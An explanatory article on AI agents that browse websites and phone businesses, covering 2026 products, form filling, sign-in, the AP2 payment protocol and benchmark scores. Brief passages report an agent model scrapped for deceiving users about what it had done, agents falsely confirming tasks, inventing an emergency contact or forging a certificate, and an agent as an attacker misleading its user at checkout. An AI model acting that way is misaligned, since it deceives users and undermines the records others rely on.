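# AI agents that use websites and make phone calls for people

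## What these agents are and what they can now be asked to do

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a user's goal by taking actions through software. While a chatbot answers a question about car repairs in text and leaves the user to call the garage, an agent can find the garage, call it or open its booking page, and use the reply to choose its next action. It repeats this process until it judges the job finished or needs something from the user. Since 2024, most of the large AI companies have released agents for ordinary errands such as reserving tables, comparing prices and filling in forms.

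Two kinds of agent carry out most of these errands. A browser agent reads web pages, clicks, types and submits forms. A voice agent holds a spoken conversation, usually by telephone. Many products now combine the two, so an errand may begin on a web page and end on a call.

A browser agent can do much more on a website when it is signed in. It can look up prices in an online shop without an account, but it needs one to see past orders or pay with a stored card. A delegated session is a browser session in which the agent has signed in as the user and acts with the user's authority. The shop receives any order the agent places in that session as the user's own.

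A consequential action is one that spends money, commits the user, discloses data, affects someone else or is hard to undo. Reading a restaurant's menu does none of these things, but reserving a table commits the user to turning up and discloses a name and phone number. Designers can add a confirmation before such an action, in which the agent describes what it is about to do and waits for the user's approval. They can also add a handoff, in which the agent passes the task, or one step of it, to a person.

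Four parties have a stake in an errand. The user asks for it, the provider builds and runs the agent, and the business is the shop, restaurant or office that the agent deals with. The fourth party is anyone else the errand affects, such as a friend whose phone number the agent passes on, or a patient who can't get an appointment because an agent has taken two for one user. Their interests can conflict. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that the company plans to fund its agent Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Meta would then earn money when a purchase goes through, even if the user would have been better off waiting.

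### A car-service booking

On 17 November 2026, Google announced that its Gemini assistant could phone businesses for the general public. In *Put Gemini to work for you*, Josh Woodward (2026), the vice president responsible for the Gemini app, described errands from his own household. Because he was launching a product, he had good reason to choose errands that went well.

*Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) describes how Woodward used Gemini to book a service appointment after the check-engine light came on in his minivan. The time had to match his availability in Google Calendar, which the agent could check for itself. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Woodward wanted the family's 2019 Honda Odyssey serviced early on a Friday and asked Gemini to try the two nearest dealerships. The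 agent looked them up on Google Maps and called both at once. It disclosed that it was an AI, waited on hold, booked a time and added the appointment to his calendar, all in under five minutes.

Most of these steps carry little risk. A wrong search on Google Maps wastes a few seconds, and the user can delete a calendar entry. The booking matters most because it commits Woodward to a time and the dealership to providing a mechanic. Calling two businesses in parallel adds another risk. If both offer a slot, the agent has to accept one and decline the other, or the user ends up with two appointments and one dealership with an empty bay. The four parties are easy to identify, though in this case the user also works for the provider. The people affected include the rest of the family, who share the minivan, and perhaps another customer who wanted that Friday slot.

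A user has some say over what the agent may agree to. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) explains that Gemini shows the user the destination number and the information it intends to share before it dials. The user can add acceptable alternatives, such as a table at 7:30 if 7:00 is taken. If the business asks for something outside the plan, Gemini ends the call and reports back. The user can read a summary and a transcript afterwards. Gemini cannot give a card number or pay over the phone, so Woodward would have had to take over if a dealership had wanted a deposit.

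The announcement included two errands. In one, Gemini went through old billing statements after a surprise $389 electricity bill and traced the cost to a heat pump that was switching on at around 4 p.m., during peak pricing. This required access to private documents but changed nothing. In the other, Gemini asked about wattage and colour, found a $10 discount code, and bought a USB-C charger through Google Pay. Google has designed the agent to pause for confirmation before it clicks "Buy". Newsroom America reports that Woodward conceded testing had not removed every mistake.

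### From Duplex to the agents of 2026

Google has worked on such calls since 2018, when it introduced Duplex, an automated system that phoned businesses in a natural-sounding voice. Google Research's *Google Duplex* presented demonstrations of the system scheduling a hair-salon appointment and calling a restaurant. By design, Duplex could converse only in the narrow domains for which Google had trained it deeply.

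When Google expanded Duplex to more of the United States in 2019, Google Assistant first looked for a free slot with online booking partners and phoned the business only if that failed (Fortune, 2019). Duplex went on to complete more than a million bookings, according to Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*. A related product, Duplex on the web, carried out tasks on mobile websites.

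The main obstacle to handling more kinds of errand was the training each one required. According to GeekRadar, a model that had learned restaurant bookings needed substantial new examples before it could handle another line of business. By 2022 Google was using LaMDA, a general language model, on live calls, while separate software tracked the progress of the conversation. The current system can work from a paragraph of written instructions instead of a collection of training calls, which largely explains how a restaurant-booking system came to phone car dealerships.

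General-purpose models changed browser work in a similar way. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", which let its model Claude view screenshots and respond with mouse and keyboard actions. Google showed a browser agent, Project Mariner, that December. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which used its own browser, and merged it into ChatGPT agent in July. None of these systems needed a custom connection to each website. Google also expanded its automated calling in 2025. *Google's AI Can Now Call Local Businesses for You* describes how people in the US could have Google Search call pet groomers or auto shops and report back on prices and availability. Users still had to make any booking themselves.

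In 2026 the companies moved from demonstrations and narrow features to assistants that take on whole errands. Google began cautiously in February, previewing a Gemini feature that operated food, grocery and ride-hailing apps on certain Pixel and Samsung phones in the US and Korea. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) shows a sample notification that Gemini has prepared a DoorDash order for the user to complete in the app. In May Google introduced Gemini Spark, a broader agent for paying subscribers, which it renamed Tasks in October. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July for jobs more complex than a typical chat request, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* (2026).

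Calling came back in September, when Google and Meta were both testing it. Pixel 11 owners could have Gemini work through phone menus and wait on hold while they followed a live transcript, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you*. Meta's test went less smoothly, and for a time human contractors handled some of Muse's calls. Both companies opened calling to the public in November, Meta on the 12th and Google on the 17th. Google's newer product still includes Duplex, and Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* describes Duplex's capabilities as part of Tasks.

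### What each company offers in December 2026

Google's Tasks agent is free in the US, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India. Users can reach it by switching the Gemini app from Chat to Task, and in the US they can also send it a text message or forward it an email. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the app has more than a billion monthly users, and that the agent can sign in to websites with stored passwords but sometimes leaves the final click to the user. Calling works only in the US, excluding five states, and only with businesses that Google has verified. The user must be an adult with a personal account and a device set to English.

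Meta's Muse agent is free, but only US subscribers who pay at least $20 a month can have it make phone calls, and a $100 tier allows heavier use (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). It can call restaurants, insurers, cable companies and other US businesses to make reservations or deal with customer service, and it will wait on hold (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*). Muse has more than 10 million users, including those who don't pay, according to an October announcement by Meta cited in *Muse тепер може здійснювати дзвінки до компаній США* (Сизов, 2026).

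OpenAI's equivalent is a set of agents called dots, which keep working after the user has closed the chat. Each runs on a separate cloud computer with its own browser, and plugins link it to over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). OpenAI launched dots on 29 September for its more expensive plans and extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. The errands OpenAI advertises are done through apps and websites. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

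In an early trial, Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer had his dot help fill out a document for an insurance broker. The agent found the lease, researched city websites and checked budget documents. Newsroom America reports that Newton was impressed but had done only limited testing. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that keeps the user's card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. The system is launching first for Pro subscribers in the US.

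xAI, the maker of Grok, has two offerings that are easy to confuse. Grok Bot, which the company launched in August for paying subscribers, has a cloud computer, signs in to the user's tools and websites, and comes back when something needs approval, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026). It can also call US businesses, and individuals who have consented. The Grok assistant itself now places calls too. EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* describes the version available by 4 December: subscribers to X Premium or a higher tier approve each call before it starts, follow a live transcript, and can join in or hang up. The calls can go to private individuals as well as businesses, which widens the circle of people who may find an AI on the line.

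Anthropic has no built-in consumer calling feature, but Keverenge notes that Claude can place calls through third-party connectors such as AgentPhone. In August 2025 the company began testing a version of Claude that works inside the Chrome browser. In April 2025 Amazon began testing Buy for Me, which purchases goods from other brands' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. Amazon has blocked another company's agent, Muse, from shopping on its own site, as Steele mentions. Also in April 2025, Microsoft announced Copilot Actions, for bookings and purchases on partner sites, and in July it added Copilot Mode to its Edge browser.

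Browser errands have thus spread across many countries, while the calling features from Google, Meta and xAI all remain confined to the United States.

### How to express a success rate

Woodward's five minutes with the dealerships don't show how often such an errand works. To measure this, researchers give an agent many tasks and grade each attempt. The most dependable method is a state check, in which the grade depends on what changed in the site or database, not on what the agent reports. An agent's report can be false. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done.

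Researchers then express the results in one of three ways. Pass@1 is the chance that the agent succeeds in a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that it succeeds in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and no attempt has any bearing on another, the formulas are short:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

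If an agent with a pass@1 of 0.49 gets three attempts at a task, the chance that all three fail is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13%, so at least one succeeds about 87% of the time. The chance that all three succeed is 0.49 × 0.49 × 0.49, or about 12%, and a company could truthfully advertise either the 87% or the 12%.

Which measure matters depends on the errand. Pass@3 suits a user who wants a price quote, can recognise a bad answer and doesn't mind asking again, while pass^3 suits someone who places the same grocery order every week and would like to stop checking it. Pass@k can be misleading for consequential actions, because a failed attempt may have effects that a later success does not undo, such as a duplicate booking.

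Real attempts at the same task are not independent. An agent that fails on a website's date picker once will probably fail on it again, and one that completes an easy form will probably complete it again. Suppose that half of the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success each time, and half are hard, with an 8% chance. The average is still 49%, but at least one of three attempts succeeds only 61% of the time, and all three succeed 36% of the time. If the agent always succeeds on 49% of tasks and never on the rest, both figures are 49%. Shared causes of failure therefore make retries less useful than the simple formula implies, and runs of successes more common. Retries can help more than the formula implies if the agent works out why it failed and improves its odds by trying a different route.

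## How an agent reads a web page, fills in a form and pays

An agent's ability to get past a website's date picker depends largely on how it receives the page and how it can act on it. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step the loop in which every browser agent works. Software captures the current page and converts it into text, an image or both. The model reads this with the user's request, and usually a record of its earlier steps, and proposes an action such as clicking a button. A browser-automation program then performs the action on the live page. The software captures the page again, and the loop repeats until the agent judges the task complete, can't make progress or decides to stop.

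The model acts on a page by writing short commands that another program carries out. In the experiments in *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026), it writes a line such as fill('12', 'hello'), and the automation program Playwright types "hello" into the element numbered 12. The model reads the page again on every turn, which makes even routine errands slow and costly. Booking travel or checking out can take tens of turns, and a job that spans several sites can take more than a hundred, according to *Position* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026). The page can also change in the seconds between reading and clicking, so the model may act on outdated information.

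### Page code, accessibility tree and screenshot

The software can give the model a page as HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. HTML is the page's code, which contains the text and the instructions for arranging it. The accessibility tree is a condensed outline that browsers maintain for screen readers and other assistive technology. It lists each heading, link, button and text box with its label and state. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows an old Wikipedia home page in all three forms. A link that takes several tags in the code is a single line in the tree, "link 'Home', clickable, visible", and a word in the screenshot.

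HTML leaves out the least, but it is very long. In *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), a text box for "Total Weight (kg)" took more than 100 lines of HTML but two entries in the accessibility tree. Enomoto and colleagues measured the difference on WorkArena, a set of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow. The average input per step was about 56,700 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) with HTML and about 6,700 with the tree. Adding a screenshot to the tree raised the average by only about 700 tokens.

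The accessibility tree depends on how well the site labels its elements. Vardanyan, who founded the browser-agent company FillApp, found that even well-known form builders have unlabelled buttons that open date pickers or menus. Some sites also place a field's help text at the far end of the code, with nothing linking it to the field. Pages that draw their contents on a canvas, as Google Sheets and Figma do, cause more trouble because the browser has no separate elements to list. *Region4Web* (2026), which condenses accessibility trees for agents, names canvas pages as a weakness of its method. A tree may also fail to show that a dialog box is covering the button the agent needs to click.

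A screenshot does show the dialog box and the contents of a canvas, but not the options inside a closed menu or anything further down the page. Small print and buttons may also be hard to make out. Even so, developers have been moving towards screenshots. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, uses them in its main experiments because every platform can supply them, while accessibility data may be incomplete or missing.

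More information does not help every model. When Enomoto and colleagues replaced the tree with HTML, the share of tasks completed rose from 55.8% to 73.3% for GPT-5.1 on its high reasoning setting, but fell from 46.4% to 27.6% for the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. Their HTML included which elements lay on top of others, and the stronger models seem to have used this to avoid clicking covered buttons. The weaker model more often referred to elements that didn't exist.

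Both models are now old, so the pattern matters more than the percentages. One exception to the pattern matters for errands, because most models did worse with HTML on tasks that involved filling in a form. With HTML, GPT-5.1 completed the equivalent of about six fewer of the 50 form tasks, though it did better at sorting and filtering lists. Perhaps the tree already contains most of what a form requires, and the rest of the code hinders the model.

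### Naming an element or clicking at a point

An agent can click on something by naming the element, as in "click button 39", or by giving its coordinates on the screen, much as a person points with a mouse. Naming the element spares the model from working out where to click, but it only works if the browser can identify the element. Coordinates work on anything visible, including a canvas, as long as the model can place the click accurately.

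The two methods also fail differently. Playwright returns an error if the agent names an element that is missing, hidden, disabled or covered by something else, or if it chooses a menu option that doesn't exist. The error shows that the action failed, and often why. A click at the wrong coordinates normally produces no error, because the browser has carried out the click it received. The agent has to detect from the next screenshot that the wrong thing happened, or that nothing did.

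Date pickers expose this weakness because each day may be a square only 24 pixels wide. In October 2025 Vardanyan tested Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which appeared to work from screenshots. It often chose the wrong day and sometimes needed several minutes of repeated attempts. Some developers draw numbered labels over the screenshot so that the model can name a number instead of a position. This works on a page with a few buttons, but on a calendar the labels overlap and the model can't read them. Vardanyan's own product combines the tree with occasional screenshots, so he stands to benefit from the comparison, though his examples are easy to check.

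### Filling in a race entry form

Suppose a user in Chicago asks her agent to enter her in a half-marathon in Lisbon. The organiser's form has boxes for her name, date of birth and emergency contact, menus for country and region, an upload for a medical certificate, and an optional cancellation policy. This mix is fairly typical, and *FormFactory* (2025), a benchmark of 20 realistic forms from fields such as finance and healthcare, includes the same kinds of input.

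The agent has to identify each box on a form, then choose which of the user's details belongs in it. Scanned paperwork has no underlying page structure to read, and there the models of mid-2025 found identifying the boxes harder than choosing what to put in them. In *FormGym* (2025), a separate tool for locating fields raised average accuracy from 5.6% to 27.0%, and location remained the largest source of error on nearly every set of forms. Properly linked labels on a web page remove most of that difficulty. The agent can still put a full name in a box meant for a first name, or enter a runner's everyday name when the race organiser wants the one in her passport. The page will accept either name because it can't check them against her passport.

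**Dates.** Our runner was born on 4 March 1990, which she would write as 03/04/1990. A Portuguese form will read that as 3 April. Had she been born on 14 March, the form would have rejected 03/14/1990 because there is no fourteenth month. Swapping the day and month gives a valid date whenever the day is 12 or lower, which is true of 144 dates a year. The day and month are the same on 12 of those, so the swap produces a wrong but valid date for the other 132, or about 36% of the year. An agent can guard against this by looking for a format hint beside the box or by choosing from a calendar that spells out the month.

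**Dependent menus.** A form's list of regions may stay empty until the agent chooses a country. If the agent tries to select Illinois before then, the browser returns an error because the option isn't there yet. Changing the country later is more dangerous, because it can reset the region to the first item on the new list, and the form will accept that item as if someone had picked it. An agent that has already filled in the region may not notice the change unless it rereads the whole form before submitting.

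**Validation errors.** Validation is a form's automatic check of what someone has entered, usually that required boxes are filled and that their contents have the right format. Some checks run in the browser, and others run on the server after submission. *Eval Analysis Summary* (2026), a report on 20 browser tasks, describes a form that rejected an email address because the part before the "@" contained the Arabic letter ت. The agent had been told to complete "the form with non-Latin characters", and it gave up, apparently believing that the address had to use them too. A Latin address might have gone through. An agent can also miss an error message, such as a line of red text at the top of a page when its screenshot shows only the bottom.

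**File upload.** Clicking "Choose file" normally opens an operating system window outside the web page. An agent limited to clicking and typing on the page can't use that window, so its developers have to give it an upload tool and access to the right file. In the same test run, from May 2026, the agent ran on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no upload tool. At least 11 of the 13 failures involved a required upload, and the agent had sometimes filled in everything else correctly. The page shows when a file is missing, but it generally checks only the type and size of a file it receives, so it would accept last year's medical certificate in place of a current one.

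**Default boxes.** Some boxes are already ticked when the form loads. One may add a cancellation policy for €12, and another may sign the runner up for a newsletter. An agent that looks only for empty boxes will miss both, and no error will appear because a ticked box is a valid answer. Both the tree and the screenshot show the tick, so the agent can find it by checking every field against what the user wanted.

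**Submission.** The last click has real consequences, and many agents ask for confirmation before making it. The agent then has to check whether the entry went through. A confirmation page with a reference number is good evidence that it did. If the page looks unchanged, the server may be slow or may have rejected the form, and a second click could enter the runner twice. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns users that Gemini may add the wrong quantity of an item or confirm that a task is done when it isn't.

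### Missing facts and guessed ones

The form also requires the name and phone number of an emergency contact, which the user has never given the agent. The agent can leave the boxes empty and ask her, or it can make up a contact.

If the agent leaves the phone number blank, the form will flag it, and the user can supply the correct number in half a minute. An invented number with the right count of digits passes validation, because the form checks the format and can't check whose number it is. The agent then sees no error, the confirmation page looks normal, and the organiser's database contains a complete record. The mistake may surface only when a medic dials the number.

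*ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark for software that extracts information from documents, grades errors in a similar way. It counts a value invented in a blank field as a critical error, along with a wrong value, a value attached to the wrong label and a checkbox in the wrong state. Leaving out a blank field is a minor error. The software reads completed forms instead of filling them in, but the same reasoning applies. People who find a gap know to ask about it, but they will probably rely on a false value.

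Some guesses fall in between because they have some basis. The agent might find a contact called "Mum" in the user's phone and enter her number. That could well be right, but the user may have wanted her husband, who will be at the race, and her mother may not want her number passed to a sports company in Portugal. Whether such a guess is acceptable depends on who will rely on it. A reasonable guess at a finishing time, which affects the runner's starting group, does little harm, but nobody should guess an allergy.

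A sensible agent would record where each value came from, such as the user's message, a saved profile or an earlier booking, and would ask the user for any required value that has no source. It can leave optional boxes empty. Asking interrupts the user more often, and a developer who measures success by completed forms has an incentive to avoid it. The instruction in the May 2026 tests to create a file "if needed" was harmless on a practice page, but an agent that followed it when entering someone in the Lisbon race would forge a medical certificate.

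### Signing in

The most cautious way to sign an agent in to an account is a handoff, in which the user takes control of the agent's browser, signs in on the web page and hands control back. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* tells users of that experimental browser agent to enter passwords and payment details this way rather than type them into the chat. The browser saves the site's cookies, small pieces of data that let the site recognise someone who has already signed in, and the agent can use them in later sessions. One handoff may therefore give the agent access for weeks, until the cookies expire or the user deletes them.

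An agent that can use stored passwords, as Google's newer Tasks agent can, doesn't have to hand control to the user to log in. Ideally, the password manager fills in the password directly, so the model never receives it and can't repeat it elsewhere. This protects the password but doesn't restrict what the agent does once it is logged in.

A site may then send a one-time code to the user's phone or email. If the agent can't read the message, it has to wait for the user, and the code may expire first. Jiang, Liu and colleagues warn that an agent that keeps trying again can get stuck in a loop or repeatedly lock the user out. On many sites each request for a new code cancels the last one, so the user may read out a code that no longer works. An agent with access to the inbox can avoid the delay by fetching the code itself, but then the code no longer serves its purpose of showing that the account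 holder is present.

CAPTCHAs are puzzles or background checks that sites use to try to tell people from automated programs. They can expire before a slow agent finishes. A product can pause to let the user solve the puzzle, and then the agent continues in the same session. The site has then checked a person who was present for only a few seconds, and it may not detect that software is doing the rest.

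### Paying

The simplest way for an agent to pay is to use a card the shop already has on file. In a delegated session this takes one click. The user can also take over at the checkout and type in the card details.

In November 2025, *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025) described a Google feature that tracks an item in a chosen size and colour until its price falls within the user's budget. Google then offers to buy it on the merchant's site through Google Pay, and does so only after the user confirms the purchase and shipping details.

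PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports a survey in which 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment. People who have signed up for an agent seem less hesitant. Birch's *Trust Me, I’m an Agent* (2026) reports that Meta has said shopping is the most common use of Muse and purchases average more than $200. When such a purchase goes wrong, the bank has little evidence to work with, because a card payment doesn't normally include a record of what the customer told the agent to buy.

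### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of technical rules for creating that record. Google announced it in September 2025. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which added rules for purchases made while the user is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and the merchant sells them. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. The fifth role is the trusted surface, a screen where the user gives approval. This screen must run on ordinary software, with no language model, because the designers treat the agent as a potential attacker. An agent that controlled the screen could show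 the user one purchase and have her sign for another.

The user's approval consists of two signed digital documents called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and by what means. The signatures let others detect any later change. A hash, a short code computed from the contents of the checkout, links the two mandates. If anyone changes an item or a price, the code no longer matches.

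When the user is present, a purchase goes as follows, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*:

1. The agent puts together a basket with the merchant, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout, with its items and prices.
2. The agent chooses a payment method from those the credential provider offers, and drafts both mandates.
3. The trusted surface displays the details. The user approves them with a fingerprint or a similar check, and the surface signs the mandates.
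4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a token, a substitute for the card number that is valid only for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the money. It and the merchant each return a signed receipt.

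The bank can still demand an extra check, such as a 3-D Secure prompt, which the user completes on a trusted surface. According to UCP, a related protocol for the shopping process, the Checkout Mandate protects the business and the Payment Mandate protects the funds. How much the user's signature proves depends on who holds the signing key. In one permitted arrangement, the agent's provider signs with its own key, so the merchant has to trust the provider's claim that the user agreed.

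When the user will be away, she signs "open" mandates that contain conditions instead of a finished order. In the documentation's example, the mandates allow the agent to buy one pair of limited-edition gold trainers in women's size 9, from one named shop, for up to $200, and they expire after an hour. The agent finds the trainers for $199 and uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact purchase. The open mandates name this key, so another agent that got hold of them couldn't use them. The merchant and the credential provider receive both sets and check the conditions with ordinary code. If they can't tell whether a condition has been met, they can ask the user to approve the purchase herself.

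The conditions can be detailed. A user might require a particular pair of socks and either red or blue shoes, in which case a basket with both pairs of shoes fails, as does one without the socks. She can also restrict the dates, shops and cards, and for repeated purchases she can set a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. If the limits are $200 per payment and $1,000 overall, and the agent has already spent $850, the credential provider refuses a $160 order because it would bring the total to $1,010. The provider enforces the cap even if the agent miscalculates or is dishonest.

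A cap limits how much the agent can lose, but the agent can still make a poor purchase within it. The gold trainers, for example, might cost $150 elsewhere. The agent also drafts the mandates, so if it has misunderstood the request, the error goes into the document that the user signs, and she has to spot it on the approval screen. Someone who approves ten of these a week may stop reading them. The mandates and receipts can later serve as evidence in a dispute, though AP2 leaves the resolution process to others.

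AP2 also protects only purchases that go through it. An agent that clicks "Buy" on a shop's website with a stored card creates no mandates, and the only spending limit is any limit on the card or set by the provider. The industry hasn't settled on one system. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, presents AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which Google helped to develop, as a joint basis for a standard. EMVCo, a technical body for card payments, is working on its own service for registering and retrieving what a consumer has authorised.

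### Typed actions

Most of the agent's trouble with the Lisbon form came from the form being designed for people. A site could instead offer the agent a function. A restaurant might publish one called "book table" that takes the date, time, number of guests and name, and returns either a booking reference or a reason for refusing. This is a typed action, meaning that each input has a defined kind, such as a date or a whole number, and the result comes back in a predictable format. The agent no longer has to find the calendar or click a square 24 pixels wide.

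Jiang, Xi and colleagues argue that websites should offer such functions, which they call "web verbs", for their most useful operations. A verb may connect to the site's own servers, or it may run a tested script that clicks through the site in a browser. Either way, someone works out the steps once and maintains them, whereas today every agent has to work them out on every visit. The inputs and outputs also leave a record that a person can read, unlike a list of several hundred clicks.

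In their best example, a traveller wants hotels in Anchorage ranked by total distance to a set of museums. With a verb for Google Maps, the agent wrote a short program that looked up every hotel-museum pair and added the distances. A browser agent that worked by clicking entered the museums as stops on a single route and used the length of that route. Every click worked and the answer looked plausible, but the length of the route was not the total the traveller had asked for. The researchers built verbs for more than ten sites and report success on all of the more than one hundred tasks they tried. Since they both wrote the verbs and chose the tasks, this shows that the approach can work where someone has done the preparation, but gives little idea of how well it would work on the rest of the web.

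Google is testing a version of this in its browser. WebMCP, which Chrome (2026) describes as a proposed web standard, lets a site register functions that an agent can call on the page. *Declarative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) shows how to turn an existing form into such a function by adding a name and a description to its code. The browser then gives the agent a list of the fields, which of them are required, and every permitted menu option. In the paper's customer-support example, the agent receives all three reasons for contacting the company without opening the menu. The form stays visible, and the user clicks "Submit" unless the site allows automatic submission. The site can also send validation errors straight to the agent, so the agent doesn't have to look for them on the page.

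The main obstacle is adoption, because sites have to write the functions and keep them working. Sites that earn money from advertising may not want visitors who never look at the page. An agent must also visit a site to find out whether it has any functions. Public access for software has had similar problems before. A travel company, for example, may let outside programs search its flights but offer seat selection and refunds only on its website. Jiang, Xi and colleagues reply that volunteers could write functions for sites that don't, much as they write browser extensions. These would still break whenever a site changed its layout, so the researchers also propose permanent labels for important page elements, which sites would have to add.

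WebMCP may still change. Chrome began a public trial of it in version 149, but the specification is a draft report and isn't on the official standards track, according to notes from a Community Group at W3C, the organisation that sets web standards. Designers also have to decide how much each function should do. A single "buy" function is convenient but may prevent an agent from comparing products first, while a function for every small step brings back the long sequences that typed actions were supposed to replace.

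Some developers think typed actions are unnecessary because better models will eventually handle any site a person can. Such models would weaken the argument that typed actions are more reliable, but calling one function would still take less computation than reading fifty screenshots and be easier to audit. Agents will need both typed actions and screenshots for the foreseeable future, since even strong supporters of typed actions expect them to cover only common operations, such as search and checkout, at first.

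Typed actions also don't solve the emergency contact problem. A function can require a phone number and reject one with too few digits, but it will accept an invented number, just as the web form did.

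## How often web tasks succeed, and where they fail

Published success rates for browser agents range from about 3% to 97%. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 93% on one set of tasks on live websites and 6.5% on another. The two tests involved different kinds of tasks, ran the model in different software and used different graders, so a success rate means little without a description of the test. Almost all the rates below are pass@1, meaning the agent had one attempt at each task.

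### Inflated scores in early 2025

By early 2025 some developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) argued that the test made agents look more capable than they were. They wrote a program that could only search Google, open one of the results and look for the answer there, and it solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks. Another weakness was that the usual grader, a language model that took the agent's final answer into account, often accepted details the agent had made up in that answer.

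The researchers then built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. The agent starts on the right site and is told not to use Google, so it has to use the site's own menus and filters. At least two people graded each run from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 completed 56%. The other four agents completed about 30%, including Browser Use, whose makers had reported close to 90% on WebVoyager.

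Scores on Online-Mind2Web have since risen to the level of the earlier WebVoyager scores. Steel's public results table, *Online-Mind2Web*, lists 97% for Browser Use's cloud agent and 93% for GPT-5.4. Each company reported its own score using its own grader, and OpenAI has not released its raw data. This is uncomfortably similar to the situation in early 2025. However, Steel also lists two systems at about 90% whose developers published all 300 runs, so outsiders can check them.

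Independent results from a Princeton project are too old to settle the matter. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes 22 evaluations of 12 models on Online-Mind2Web, with scores from 18% to 42%. All the models date from 2025, and the project has paused adding new ones. Most of the rise in scores since then is probably real, because models have also improved a lot on other tests. But a gap of a few points between two developers' own scores doesn't show a buyer which agent is better.

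Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) report in *Odysseys* that the best models are approaching the maximum score on short tasks confined to one site. Their test has 200 longer tasks that span several live sites, derived from real browsing sessions. They found pass/fail grading too crude for these tasks, so they graded each one on about six separate criteria.

### Copied sites, and tasks that change data

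The tasks in Online-Mind2Web mostly involve finding things. Booking and buying are harder to test because they change the website's data, and researchers can't let hundreds of test runs place real orders. One solution is to run the tests on a copy of the website.

WebArena (2023) has 812 tasks on five applications that researchers run on their own machines: a shop, a forum, a content management system, a map and a site for software projects. A script checks the result, such as whether the right item is in the cart. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), people succeed on about 78% of the tasks, so an agent's score is better compared with that than with 100%. The book gives a range of 35–45% for the best agents, which is now out of date.

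*REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, tests agents on 112 tasks across copies of 11 consumer sites, including Airbnb, DoorDash, Gmail and OpenTable. One task is to rebook the user's last well-rated lodging in London for two nights in December and message the landlord about the earlier stay. Prices, dates and availability never change, so every agent faces identical conditions. Software grades the agent's actions by comparing the site's stored data before and after the task, and a language model grades only the tasks that call for a written answer. The researchers can also add slow pages or errors on purpose, which they couldn't do on the real sites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result in 2025, completing 41% of the tasks. The copies open with the user already signed in and have no CAPTCHAs, so an agent could do well on them and still fail to get past the login or a CAPTCHA on the real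 site.

Web Bench tests agents on live sites and separates reading tasks from writing tasks. Skyvern, which sells a browser agent, built it in 2025 with the testing company Halluminate. It has 5,750 tasks on 452 sites, drawn from the thousand most visited in the world. In reading tasks, agents find and extract information. Writing tasks include logging in, filling in forms and downloading files. Skyvern's *Web Bench* reports that every agent did much worse at writing than at reading. Claude 3.7 did best at reading and overall, and Skyvern's own agent did best at writing. People checked every result, but Skyvern's finding that its own product leads in the harder category still needs independent confirmation.

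### Real purchases, bookings and applications

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such errands on real sites without completing them. Its 153 tasks cover 144 sites and include purchases, reservations and job applications. A person first does each task and identifies the network request that would place the order or send the application. While an agent works, a browser extension watches for that request, records its contents and blocks it before it reaches the site's server. The agent therefore uses the real site, including its login pages and bot checks, until the final submission. A model judge then compares the agent's run with the person's.

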